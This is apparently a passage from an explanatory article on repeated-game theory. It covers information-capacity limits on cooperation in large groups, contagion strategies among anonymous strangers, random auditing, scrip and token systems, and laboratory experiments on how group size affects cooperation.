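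They then show that C also limits the total information about individual players. Because the players' outcomes are independent, the amounts of information the signal reveals about each one separately add up to no more than the amount it reveals about all of them together, which is at most C. The sum can be smaller. For example, if a group has two players who each produce a good outcome half the time, and it learns only whether the number of good outcomes is even, the signal reveals whether the two outcomes match but nothing about either player's outcome on its own.

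The average player's share of the information is therefore at most C/N, and average detectability is at most κ²C/N. Putting this into the bound from the 2023 paper, with ū again the range of payoffs in the stage game, gives the main result, their Theorem 1. Every Nash equilibrium is ε-myopic for

ε = √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ) × κ × ū

That is, players could gain at most ε, on average, by playing for the current round alone.

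Suppose that a million players in the public goods game with c = 0.4 see only a pass or a fail, and that π = 0.1 and δ = 0.9. Then κ is 11.3, ū is 1.4 and C is at most 0.69, so

ε = √(9 × 0.00000069) × 11.3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.04

A player who contributes could gain 0.4 by not contributing, so if the average gain is at most 0.04, players contribute at most about 10 percent of the time. For 10,000 players, the same calculation gives an ε of about 0.4, which rules out almost nothing. The formula gives a loose bound, partly because κ has to cover the worst possible signal.

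We can also use the theorem in reverse to find how patient the players would have to be. For a million players to contribute all the time in this example, δ must be at least the value shown here.

| What the group sees each round | Highest C | C/N | Lowest δ not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 0.69 | 0.0000007 | 0.9989 |
| Number of good outcomes | 13.8 | 0.000014 | 0.979 |
| Every player's outcome | 693,000 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

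These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so reaching the value in the last column does not mean that cooperation is possible. For instance, the number of good outcomes does not show who produced the bad ones.

For a fixed δ, the information required grows in proportion to N. At δ = 0.9, full contribution requires at least about 100 bits per round with a million players and 1,000 with ten million.

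In general, if N and δ change together so that

(1 − δ)N/C

grows without limit, all Nash equilibria become ε-myopic for any ε above zero. Methods like those in the earlier papers would give this conclusion only if (1 − δ)²N grew without limit relative to the logarithm of the number of signals. Suppose that the signal is pass or fail and that the discount rate falls in proportion to 1/√N. Then (1 − δ)²N stays constant, so the older methods settle nothing, while (1 − δ)N grows like √N and Theorem 1 rules out cooperation.

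The bound holds no matter which players see the signals, because Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove it for a game in which only a neutral mediator sees them and then privately tells each player what to do.

### Where the limit bites

A market price, the state of a fishery and a team's total output are each a single signal, however many people affect it. If the measurement error stays the same size, the capacity of such a signal does not grow with the group, even if the signal can take infinitely many values. Players who see only such a signal need 1/(1 − δ) to grow at least in proportion to N.

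The ratio of capacity to group size, C/N, stays roughly constant when the group monitors people separately. Sugaya and Wolitzky give eBay and Airbnb as examples, where each seller or host has their own ratings. Capacity also grows with N when players meet in pairs and observe their partners. In these settings, patient players satisfy the necessary condition at any group size.

The limit concerns the average player, so a few people can still have strong incentives. Suppose that one seller chooses between high and low quality, and N − 1 buyers each decide whether to buy. A buyer gains 1 from a high-quality product and loses 1 on a low-quality one, while high quality costs the seller 1. Everyone sees a signal of which quality the seller delivered, which carries at most one bit. Even with an error rate of 0.1, this signal can give every player a payoff of 0.875, out of a possible 1, in a market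 of any size, if δ is at least 0.59. One bit is enough because only the seller is tempted to deviate and the signal is entirely about the seller. Averaged over all players, the temptation is 1/N, which is small in a large market, so this counts as nearly myopic play under the theorem.

### Auditing at random

A group that can punish individuals needs much less information than it would get by watching everyone all the time. Suppose each player has a 1 percent chance of being audited in each round, and an audit reveals that player's outcome to everyone. As in the example of collective punishment, π is 0.1, the payoff range is 1 and a player gains 0.2 by defecting. Defecting raises the chance of a bad outcome by 0.8, so it raises the chance that an audit finds one by 0.008. A penalty of 0.2/0.008 = 25 after each such finding deters defection. Mistaken penalties reduce a player's payoff by 0.001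 × 25 = 0.025 per round on average, the same as if the group checked everyone in every round and used a penalty of 0.25.

The penalty is 25 whether there are 1,000 players or 10,000. A player's future payoffs are large enough for this penalty if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 25, which means δ is at least 0.96. By contrast, the best threshold on the number of good outcomes required a penalty of about 380 million with 10,000 players. In a group of 1,000, there are ten audits per round, which carry at most 6.9 units of information, almost exactly the limit for the number of good outcomes. The two signals can therefore be about equally informative, but only the audits allow the group to single out a defector.

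If the group can carry out only ten audits per round, whatever its size, the chance of an audit falls to 10/N and the necessary penalty rises to 0.025N, which is 250 for 10,000 players and 25,000 for a million. So 1/(1 − δ) has to grow in proportion to N. The single-round bound gives the same result for this type of signal. Pai and colleagues note that revealing the actions of k randomly chosen players out of N is differentially private with p = 0 and q = k/N, which limits the gain that punishment can offset to δ/(1 − δ) × k/N of the payoff range. Averaging over the game matters mainly when players see a little about everybody in every round.

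This calculation takes for granted that a group can impose a penalty of 25 on one player while everyone else carries on as before. In a repeated game, the penalty has to consist of the other players' later actions, and with thousands of players there will always be some who have just had bad luck. Theorem 2 of Sugaya and Wolitzky shows that it can be done. It covers games with bounded payoffs in which the public signal consists of a separate, independent signal about each player. Let η be the smallest detectability of any deviation in which a player never takes the prescribed action, ignoring signals with a probability below η. If

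(1 − δ) × ln N / η

goes to zero, a folk theorem holds. Equilibria then exist for all payoffs that are better for everyone than an equilibrium of the stage game, except those too close to the limits of what is feasible. In the public goods game with c = 0.4, this includes any common payoff strictly between 0 and 0.6.

With random auditing, both η and C/N are proportional to the chance of an audit, so the condition becomes that (1 − δ)N × ln N / C goes to zero. This differs from the condition in Theorem 1 only by the factor ln N, which is about 6.9 for a thousand players and 13.8 for a million.

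The theorem also requires payoffs to stay bounded as the number of players grows. It does not apply, for example, when N firms compete on price in a market whose size is proportional to N, because a firm that undercuts its rivals wins the whole market, and its gain from deviating grows with N.

### Keeping score in blocks

Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin's standard proof of the folk theorem with noisy public signals adjusts all players' future payoffs after every round. Each adjustment may be small, but N of them together can push the group's payoffs far outside the set achievable in equilibrium. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore divide the game into blocks of T rounds, with T proportional to 1/(1 − δ).

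1. At the start of a block, a public random draw determines the payoffs that the players aim for.
2. During the block, they take the actions that produce those payoffs. Each player has a score, which depends only on the signals about that player.
3. At the end of the block, the scores change the odds in the next draw, so a player with a low score can expect lower payoffs in the next block.

In the auditing example, a player's score could fall by 25 whenever an audit finds a bad outcome and rise by 0.025 every round, which makes the average change zero for a player who cooperates. In a block of 10,000 rounds, audits find about ten bad outcomes for such a player, give or take three. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the score typically ends within about 80 of zero, which is small compared with the 10,000 units of payoff at stake in the block. The next draw can easily make up for the remaining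 difference.

Occasionally, though, a player is so unlucky that no further reduction is possible. That player then has no reason to cooperate for the rest of the block and does whatever is best in the current round. The others have to change their actions too, which can ruin the block for everyone.

The ln N arises because all players' scores must be likely to stay within bounds at once. The probability that a given player's score goes out of bounds is at most about e^(−bη/(1 − δ)), where b is a constant, and the probability that this happens to at least one of N players is at most about N times that bound. Keeping the combined bound to 1 percent requires bη/(1 − δ) to be at least ln(100N), which is 11.5 for a thousand players and 18.4 for a million. Going from a thousand players to a million therefore requires 1/(1 − δ) to be only 1.6 times as large.

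Because everyone suffers when one player's score goes out of bounds, players would have a reason to manipulate each other's scores if they could. Separate signals about each player prevent this manipulation. Sugaya and Wolitzky don't know whether the theorem holds without separate signals.

The two theorems leave some cases unresolved. For example, if δ and the chance of an audit stay fixed while N grows, (1 − δ)N/C stays constant, so Theorem 1 doesn't rule out cooperation. But (1 − δ) × ln N / η grows slowly, so Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee it.

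### What a coupon records

Scrip systems can work in large populations without audits because each player's balance reflects the services that player has provided and received. The following comparison is an inference rather than a theorem, since the scrip game does not meet Sugaya and Wolitzky's assumptions.

Suppose that 1,000 players trade scrip, with δ = 0.95. A record of who paid whom in a round has about a million possible values, including that nobody paid anyone, so it carries at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, units of information. For large N, the limit is about 2 ln N. Each round has a discount rate of only (1 − δ)/N. The quantity that has to grow without limit for Theorem 1 to rule out cooperation is therefore about

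((1 − δ)/N) × N / (2 ln N) = (1 − δ)/(2 ln N)

This value is 0.0036 for 1,000 players and 0.0018 for a million. It falls as the population grows, so the condition for impossibility does not hold.

Only one player works in each round, so everyone's average temptation looks negligible when measured over a single round. It is fairer to group N rounds into one period, in which each player makes one request on average. The discount rate per period is then about 1 − δ and the capacity is at most about 2N ln N, so the ratio does not change.

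The scrip game, however, does not satisfy the theorem's assumption that every outcome has a probability of at least π whatever a player does. A player who refuses to work never earns a coupon, and payments are recorded without error. Without noise, one bit per round can be enough, as with the strictest threshold rule, so the theorem would not apply to scrip whatever the ratio was. The theorem also assumes that the stage game stays the same, but in the scrip game balances carry over from round to round.

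Players in a scrip system don't need to consult the record. Someone who turns down a worthwhile job gives up the coupon it would have earned. Only that player bears the loss, which is the same size in a population of a thousand as in one of a million.

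## Can cooperation survive when players see only their own encounters?

Scrip works among strangers because anyone can check whether a player has a coupon to pay with. Economists have also asked how much cooperation is possible when strangers know nothing about each other. In the anonymous random matching model, an even number N of players split into random pairs each round, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. Players see what their partner does, but they learn nothing about the other pairs and don't recognize past partners. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that self-interested players can sometimes sustain cooperation under these conditions.

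In a rescaled version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects alone gets 1 + g and the other gets −l, where g = 1 and l = 0.5.

### One defection spreads

Under Kandori's rule, players cooperate until they commit or suffer a defection, and from then on they defect against everyone. This is a threshold rule that tolerates no defections. Victims can't find the player who cheated them, so they punish whomever they meet next. Those partners do the same, and eventually the punishment reaches the original defector. Theorists call this spread "contagion" and describe players who have begun to defect as "infected".

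With four players, the payoff from starting a contagion is easy to calculate. The first defector gets 2. In the next round, two players are infected. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, get 0, and nothing changes. With probability 2/3 each of them meets a cooperator and gets 2, and from then on everybody defects. The expected payoff from the second round on, v, therefore satisfies

v = (2/3) × 2 + (1/3)δv, so v = 4/(3 − δ)

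Steady cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ). Nobody wants to start a contagion if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + 4δ/(3 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least 0.69. Two players who always face each other need only 0.5.

In a large population, the number of infected players roughly doubles every round at first, then grows more slowly once infected players often meet each other. A cooperator stays uninfected only by meeting another cooperator, so if a share x of the population cooperates in one round, about x² does in the next. Starting from one defector among 1,000 players, about 400 are infected after nine rounds, 870 after eleven and nearly all after thirteen. Making the population a thousand times as large adds only about ten rounds.

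The table shows the lowest δ that deters a first defection. For comparison, the last column shows the δ players would need if they could recognize each other and only the victim retaliated. A given pair meets once every N − 1 rounds on average, so this δ is 1 − 1/N.

| Players | Contagion | Only the victim retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
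| 1,000,000 | 0.965 | 0.999999 |

*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) gives a general condition under which contagion deters the first defection, which is that (1 − δ) × log N goes to zero. Bilateral retaliation requires (1 − δ)N to be small. At any fixed δ, contagion fails once N is large enough. At δ = 0.9, for example, defecting raises a player's normalized payoff by about 0.26 among 1,000 players and 0.74 among a million.

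### Will a witness join in?

Players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Someone who suffers a defection in the first round knows that only two people are infected, and might prefer to keep cooperating to slow the contagion. Cooperating with an uninfected partner means giving up g now, and leaves three players infected in the next round instead of four. The number infected doubles each round, so it takes about 0.4 rounds to grow from three to four. The delay is therefore worth at most 0.4 extra encounters with a cooperator, or about 0.4(1 + g). With g = 1 this is 0.8, less than the 1 given up, so players who suffer a defection always join in the punishment.

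If a lone defector instead gets only 1.2, so that g = 0.2, the delay can be worth 0.5, and a sufficiently patient witness won't punish. With 1,000 players, a δ of at least 0.82 deters the first defection, but witnesses punish only if δ is at most about 0.89, so the threat isn't credible when players have δ = 0.99.

Kandori solves this by assuming a large l, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Pei (2023) points out in *Lecture 16* that the required loss becomes implausibly large as N grows. A witness in the second round has only one chance in N − 1 of meeting the other infected player, so l must be large enough to offset that low probability. In the example with g = 0.2 and 1,000 players, extremely patient witnesses would punish only if l were about 300 times the payoff from mutual cooperation. Camera and Gioffré (2014) prove in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that N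 − 2 times that payoff is always enough.

### Amnesties

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removes the need for a large loss by letting punishment end at random. After each round, everyone sees the same random number. With probability 1 − q, it triggers an amnesty, and all players go back to cooperating. A punishment t rounds away matters only if no amnesty comes first, so its weight is (δq)ᵗ instead of δᵗ. With q = 0.85, players with δ = 0.99 have the same incentives as players with δ = 0.84 under permanent punishment, which is within the range that sustains cooperation.

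In his proof, Ellison chooses q so that players are exactly indifferent about starting a contagion. A player who has seen a defection then strictly prefers to join the contagion, because one more infected player makes less difference when others are already infected, and because cooperating risks losing l. Cooperation is therefore possible for any g, l and N if δ is high enough.

The players can also do without the random number by splitting the rounds into several separate games played in rotation. With 15 such games and δ = 0.99, a defection affects only every fifteenth round, and the discount factor within each game is 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. In *Beyond Grim*, Camera and Gioffré (2018) study punishments of this kind and find that players with any δ above zero can cooperate if g is small enough.

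Amnesties also limit the damage from mistakes. Wolitzky notes that this works when mistakes become rare in a population of fixed size, but fails if the expected number of mistakes per round stays constant as the population grows. If each of 1,000 players defects by accident once in 1,000 rounds, at least one player does so in 63 percent of rounds.

### Beyond the prisoner's dilemma

Contagion relies on defection being the best choice in the current round, whatever the partner does. Suppose sellers choose the quality of a product and buyers decide whether to buy it. A buyer who receives a bad product early in the game still expects the next seller to deliver a good one. Refusing to buy would only hurt the buyer, so contagion never starts.

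*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) nevertheless proves a folk theorem for any stage game that meets a mild condition on payoffs. The players need no communication, records or public random numbers. Wolitzky explains how such strategies can give incentives to players nobody can identify. For a long block of rounds, one player is supposed to defect while everyone else cooperates. If a second player defects too, the others meet defectors about twice as often, which they can detect statistically. Like other folk theorems, this one holds N fixed and lets δ approach 1.

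### Meeting in larger groups

Contagion spreads faster when players meet in groups of more than two. In *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) consider a population of 12 with δ = 0.9, in which full cooperation always gives each player a payoff of 1. If the players meet in pairs, contagion deters the first defection as long as defecting adds no more than 0.70 to a player's payoff in that round. This limit rises to 0.79 for groups of three, 0.82 for four, 0.85 for six and 0.90 when all twelve play together.

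Everyone in a group sees a defection, so defection spreads back to the defector sooner, and a witness can do less to slow the spread. Duffy and Xie find that both conditions become easier to meet in larger groups if players are patient enough. With less patient players, larger groups don't always help. The comparison holds the population fixed, so it doesn't imply that larger populations cooperate more easily.

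### A few bad apples

All these strategies assume that everyone is rational and follows the plan. Ellison pointed out that contagion would not support cooperation if even one player always defected. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that no strategies can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous population if some players may be "bad" (always defect) and the probability distribution of their number is smooth, however patient the other players are.

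The proof uses the fact that a rational player can imitate a bad one. If n of the other players are bad, a rational player who always defects makes the population behave exactly as if n + 1 players were bad. When n and n + 1 bad players are about equally likely, imitating a bad player hardly changes the situations the imitator can expect to face.

Let Δ be the largest difference that adding one bad player makes to the probability of any set of numbers of bad players. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an imitator's expected payoff is at most Δ below what bad players get. In equilibrium, imitation can't be profitable, so bad players can do better than rational ones by at most Δ. But whenever a rational player cooperates, a bad player does better in that round by at least some amount c. Rational players can therefore cooperate at most a fraction

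Δ/c + Δ

of the time, where the second Δ covers the case in which nobody is bad.

With g = 1 and l = 0.5, c is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose each player is independently bad with probability 1 percent. For 1,000 players, Δ is 0.126 and the limit is 75 percent, which rules out little. The limit falls to 24 percent for 10,000 players, 8 percent for 100,000 and 2.4 percent for a million. The formula doesn't contain δ, so more patience cannot help. By contrast, the earlier theorems of Green and Sabourian held δ fixed as the population grew.

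The distribution is smooth if Δ goes to zero as N grows. With independent types, whether it does depends on the expected number of bad players rather than their share. If the expected number stays at one, Δ is about 0.37 and the bound is useless, but if it is 100, Δ is about 0.04. The theorem also does not apply if everyone knows that the number of bad players is even, because a single imitator would make it odd. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this case rather artificial.

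Anonymity is a more substantial assumption: payoffs depend only on a player's own action and on how many others take each action. The theorem holds even if players see everything that happens, because they still can't punish a particular player. Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating in every round. Scrip systems don't meet these conditions, because free riders soon run out of coupons.

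### Recognizing partners and passing on news

If players recognize each other, they can retaliate against individual defectors and go on cooperating with everyone else. Bad players then spoil only their own encounters, but this requires the δ in the last column of the table. Wolitzky reports a further theorem that for less patient players, if each is bad with some fixed probability and (1 − δ)N is large, cooperation collapses even though they recognize their partners. Each player observes only one other per round, so keeping track of N people takes on the order of N rounds, which makes punishment too distant to matter.

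Under random matching, a defector's partner sees the defection clearly, and the observations from all the pairs add up to a complete record of the round. But these observations are scattered across the population, and the defector's next partner usually doesn't know about the defection. This obstacle differs from the scarcity of information that channel capacity measures. When sellers see only a market price, they can't get clear evidence about any one seller even by sharing everything they observe.

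Communication can solve this second problem. Wolitzky describes a model, developed with Sugaya, in which partners talk before they play and can tell each other what they think of every other member of the population. The amount of information in this gossip grows with N. Gossip supports a folk theorem if (1 − δ) × log N goes to zero. Contagion deters a first defection under the same condition, but gossip still works when some players are bad.

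### Seeing a sample of a partner's past

Players may also see part of a stranger's record. In Heller and Mohlin's *Observations on Cooperation* (2018), members of an infinite population see a few randomly chosen past actions of each new partner. The players are arbitrarily patient, and a small fraction of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of payoff. Cooperation is possible if players see at least two actions and l is greater than g. They then use a threshold on the number of defections in the sample, cooperating if there are none, defecting if there are two or more, and defecting with some probability if there is exactly one.

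Whether players want to punish depends on which is larger, l or g. A partner with defections on record is more likely to defect again. Defecting against a defector saves l, while defecting against a cooperator gains g. If l is larger, players prefer to defect against partners with bad records, which deters defection. If g is larger, as in the example with g = 1 and l = 0.5, they prefer to defect against partners with good records, and only universal defection survives. This result assumes that players base their actions only on what they see of the partner. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin rule out only full cooperation.

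More detailed records don't necessarily help. If players also see what a partner's past opponents did, cooperation requires g to be less than (l + 1)/2. In the example that limit is 0.75, which is still too low for cooperation. But if the sample shows only how the partner treated people who cooperated, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma, because punishing a defector doesn't appear on the punisher's record.

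The partner can't edit these sampled records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) lets players decide whether to disclose signals about their own past actions, and proves an anti-folk theorem for sufficiently long-lived players.

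## How do groups of people behave in repeated dilemmas?

Players who are patient enough to sustain cooperation may still doubt that the others will cooperate. Economists call this doubt strategic uncertainty. The theorems leave it out, because in an equilibrium each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. Strategic uncertainty helps explain why larger groups cooperate less in laboratory experiments, even when full cooperation is an equilibrium at every group size.

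### The same critical discount factor for two players and nine

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, designed a prisoner's dilemma for groups of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 players that keeps the main payoffs the same across group sizes. Each player gets 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. If a fraction x of the other players cooperate, a cooperator gets x − (1 − x)l and a defector gets x(1 + g). At every group size, a lone defector therefore gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l.

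Under the trigger rule (cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever), the critical discount factor is g/(1 + g). With g = l = 1, it is 0.5 for both a pair and a group of nine. In earlier experiments, a larger group could have cooperated less either because cooperation was harder to sustain in equilibrium or because players were less confident that others would try it. This design rules out the first explanation by keeping the critical discount factor the same for both group sizes.

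To see how confidence depends on group size, suppose a player believes that each of the others will follow the trigger rule with probability p, independently, and will otherwise always defect. Cooperation lasts only if all N − 1 of them follow the rule. At p = 0.8, the chance of this is 80 percent in a pair but only 17 percent in a group of nine. When g = l, attempting to cooperate costs g in the first round, whatever the others do, and gains 1 in every later round if they all follow the rule. The attempt is worthwhile if

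p^(N−1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g

In the experiment, players could change their action at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. This ending rule is equivalent to a continuation probability of 0.9983 per tenth of a second. With g = l = 1, the formula requires p to be at least 0.2 percent in a pair and 45 percent in a group of nine.

The 142 participants each played 21 games, in groups that changed from game to game. They could see what share of their group was cooperating, but in groups of three or more they could not tell who was defecting. In the sessions where players could only cooperate or defect, the average cooperation rate fell steadily with group size, from 57 percent in pairs to 13 percent in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate, with rates 29 and 45 percentage points higher in the last seven games than in the first seven.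 Groups of four or more showed no such improvement, and lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute of a game.

The model predicts this decline but not its size. Risk dominance, a common criterion, selects the strategy that is better when p is one half. It implies that players should have attempted to cooperate even in groups of nine, because the required p was only 45 percent. But this figure is based on people reacting within a tenth of a second. If they need a second, the required p is about 60 percent in a group of nine but only 2 percent in a pair.

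Raising either g or l to 2 reduced cooperation and weakened the effect of group size, since there was less cooperation to lose. With g = 2, the effect of group size was no longer statistically significant. In half of the sessions, players could use a slider to choose any level of cooperation. They cooperated much less than players who had to choose between full cooperation and none, even though they could have started low and built up trust gradually. Takezawa considered this kind of gradual adjustment a possible route to cooperation in large groups.

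### Trading group size against temptation

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, independently ran a similar experiment with groups of 2, 4 and 10 and a continuation probability of 3/4. After each round, players learned only whether all the others had cooperated. A cooperator earned $20 if they had, and a defector earned $11 if they had not. Cooperating cost a player a fixed amount, either $9 or $1, whatever the others did. The critical discount factor is 0.5 when this cost is $9 and 0.1 when it is $1, regardless of the number of players.

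The researchers chose the costs so that a larger group with a smaller temptation would require the same p as a smaller group with a larger temptation. The 252 participants in these treatments each played 20 games, and the cooperation rates below come from the last five.

| Players | Cost of cooperating | Required p | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
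| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

Cooperation fell sharply with group size at both costs. If people expected the other players to all do the same thing, adding players would not make cooperation riskier, and only the cost would matter. In later rounds, pairs with a cost of $9 cooperated about as much as groups of four with a cost of $1, as the calculation with independent beliefs predicts. The prediction fits the other two treatments less well, because cooperation almost disappeared in groups of four with a cost of $9.

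The calculation is also less accurate for first rounds, where a low cost led many more people to try cooperating than the required p would suggest. In the groups of ten, more than a third of the players cooperated in the first round, but in the last five games no player ever saw all nine others cooperate.

People adjusted when group size changed halfway through a session. With a cost of $9, first-round cooperation jumped from 18 to 60 percent when groups of four became pairs. When pairs became groups of four, it declined more gradually and reached 17 percent by the last game.

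When groups of four with a cost of $9 could exchange messages before a game, cooperation rose from almost nothing to 95 percent in the first round and 80 percent in later rounds. This benefit disappeared when Boczoń and colleagues lowered the continuation probability to one half, exactly the critical value. Talk can help people coordinate on an equilibrium, but here it did not make up for weak incentives.

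### How many cooperators do people require?

The trigger rule requires all N − 1 other players to cooperate. In *Emergence of frequency-dependent cooperative strategies in iterated social dilemma*, Shinada and Kameda (2003) examined whether people in groups of seven follow this rule. Before each decision, participants saw all the others' choices from the previous three rounds. As the game went on, they responded more strongly to the number of others who had cooperated in the previous round. But their threshold was more lenient than the six cooperators the trigger rule would require.

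In *Choice of strategies in a social dilemma*, Watabe (1992) experimentally tested the argument for the trigger rule, which is that nobody can free ride if everyone adopts it. A later experiment with groups of four, *社会的ジレンマ状況における戦略選択の効果* ("The effect of strategy choice in social dilemma situations"), let people choose among several strategies. They did not favour the trigger rule in any of the experiment's three conditions, which contradicted Watabe's result.

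A lenient threshold can sustain cooperation despite mistakes, but it also gives each player a reason to defect while others cooperate. A further treatment by Boczoń and colleagues illustrates this problem with groups of four that needed only two players to cooperate to succeed. Cooperation was lower than in pairs where both players had to cooperate, even though two of the four could defect without the group failing. This was because each player preferred that the others cooperate, and nothing determined which two should do so.

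### Strangers with and without tokens

A currency lets people cooperate without agreeing on how many defectors to tolerate. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, tested its effect on 448 students in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 32, with a continuation probability of 0.93. In each round, players were paired anonymously and at random, and one randomly chosen member of each pair could help the other. If that player helped, the helper earned 2 points and the recipient 20. Otherwise both earned 8.

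Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, explain that all players could see how much their group cooperated, so defections were as easy to detect in large groups as in small ones. Refusing to help gains a player 6 points once. If everyone then stops helping, each player's average falls from 11 points per round to 8. Permanent punishment therefore deters refusals in groups of any size if δ is at least 2/3, and δ was well above that, at 0.93.

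In half the sessions, players also had tokens that were worth no points, with one token per person on average. A recipient could offer one in exchange for help, but nobody had to use or accept them.

| Group size | Help given without tokens | Help given with tokens, when the recipient had one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

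Without tokens, people helped each other much less often as groups grew, but with tokens the rate of help did not differ significantly between group sizes. Pairs did worse with tokens than without. They could already repay each other directly, whereas people in a group of 32 had only a 3.2 percent chance of meeting the same person in the next round.

The last column of the table overstates the benefit of tokens, because it leaves out encounters in which the recipient had none. These made up 39.5 percent of encounters in groups of four, and across the token sessions players helped in only 13.9 percent of them. When both kinds of encounter are counted, the overall rate of help in groups of four is roughly 39 percent, lower than the 49 percent without tokens. If the same proportions held in groups of 32, the overall rate would be about 37 percent, compared with 28.5 percent without tokens. Tokens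 would then still increase help in the largest groups, but by much less than the table suggests.

Another experiment that Bigoni and colleagues report avoids most of these shortages. Players in groups of eight took turns giving and receiving help, and each of the first recipients started with one token, so every recipient always has a token to spend if everyone trades. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75. By the last game, players gave help in 71.9 percent of all encounters with tokens and 47.1 percent without.

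Bigoni and colleagues say tokens help partly because they work even if only some people use them, since nobody has to organize a punishment. In a related experiment with groups of four, people who helped less than 40 percent of the time earned less when there were tokens, and people who helped more often earned more.

### Do people stop working at a certain balance?

In the scrip model, players work only if the requester can pay and their own balance is below a threshold. People in the experiment by Camera and colleagues came close to following the first condition. Without tokens, helpers helped for free 45.6 percent of the time. When the recipient had a token, 50.4 percent of helpers asked for the token in return, 44.0 percent refused to help, and very few helped for free.

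The evidence on the second half is less direct. Camera and colleagues set no limit on how many tokens a player could hold, and Bigoni and colleagues report that players did not accumulate too many. This is consistent with a threshold, but we would expect the same if players always worked and always spent. In a large population with an average of one token per person, about 94 percent of such players would hold three tokens or fewer, because half would have none, a quarter would have one, and so on.

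Oversupply is a better test, because people who follow a threshold should stop working when they have plenty of tokens. Bigoni and colleagues put players in groups of eight and gave each player five tokens at the start, ten times the usual supply. That was enough to buy help for ten rounds, but after the 20 guaranteed rounds, players could expect only about three more. They calculate that trading tokens for help is then no longer an equilibrium. By the last game, players exchanged tokens for help in only 13.7 percent of the encounters where this was possible, compared with 74.0 percent under the usual supply.

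This resembles the monetary crash in the scrip model and the babysitting co-op's second breakdown. But the players in the laboratory could have ignored the tokens and helped each other for free, as players without tokens did almost half the time. Instead, overall cooperation fell to 14.6 percent, so a badly managed currency led to less cooperation than having no currency. The experiment involved only 48 people in two sessions, and it doesn't identify the balance at which any particular person stopped working.

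### Punishing one person or everyone

In the token experiments, only the person who refuses to help goes without payment. Among the experiments described here, this is the closest to the targeted sanctions that have an advantage in large groups according to Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorems. But tokens also give people a simple rule to coordinate on, so either feature could explain their success.

Experiments that give players information about individuals have had mixed results. Bigoni and colleagues describe one with groups of four and a continuation probability of 0.95. Players cooperated 81.5 percent of the time when they could see their partners' identities and past actions, and about 59 percent when they could not. In another experiment, the cooperation rate was 37.5 percent when helpers could pay to see an anonymous recipient's record and 49.4 percent when recipients could pay to make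 a helper's action public, compared with 48.2 percent without these options. Neither option significantly improved cooperation.

None of these experiments includes the noise that makes collective punishment fail in the theory. The experiments gave players different kinds of information about the others, but it was always accurate. A direct test would make each player's outcome sometimes bad by accident, and compare punishing the whole group with punishing individuals in groups of different sizes.

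Even a group of 32 would be too small to show the full effect. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that cooperation produces a bad outcome one time in ten, defection produces one nine times in ten, and defecting gains a fifth of the payoff range. The group could punish everyone whenever there are fewer than 26 good outcomes. If everyone cooperated, this would still happen in about 3.6 percent of rounds, and a penalty of about 4.7 times the payoff range would deter defection. Mistaken punishments would reduce each player's payoff by about 0.17 of the range per round, compared with 0.025 if the group penalized only the individuals with bad outcomes. Players would still have up to 0.83 of the range per round to lose. At δ = 0.93, this adds up to about 11 times the range over all future rounds, which is more than the penalty requires. The theory predicts a difference in earnings at this size,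 but collective punishment could still sustain cooperation. For it to fail outright, an experiment would need several hundred players, much noisier outcomes or a lower continuation probability.
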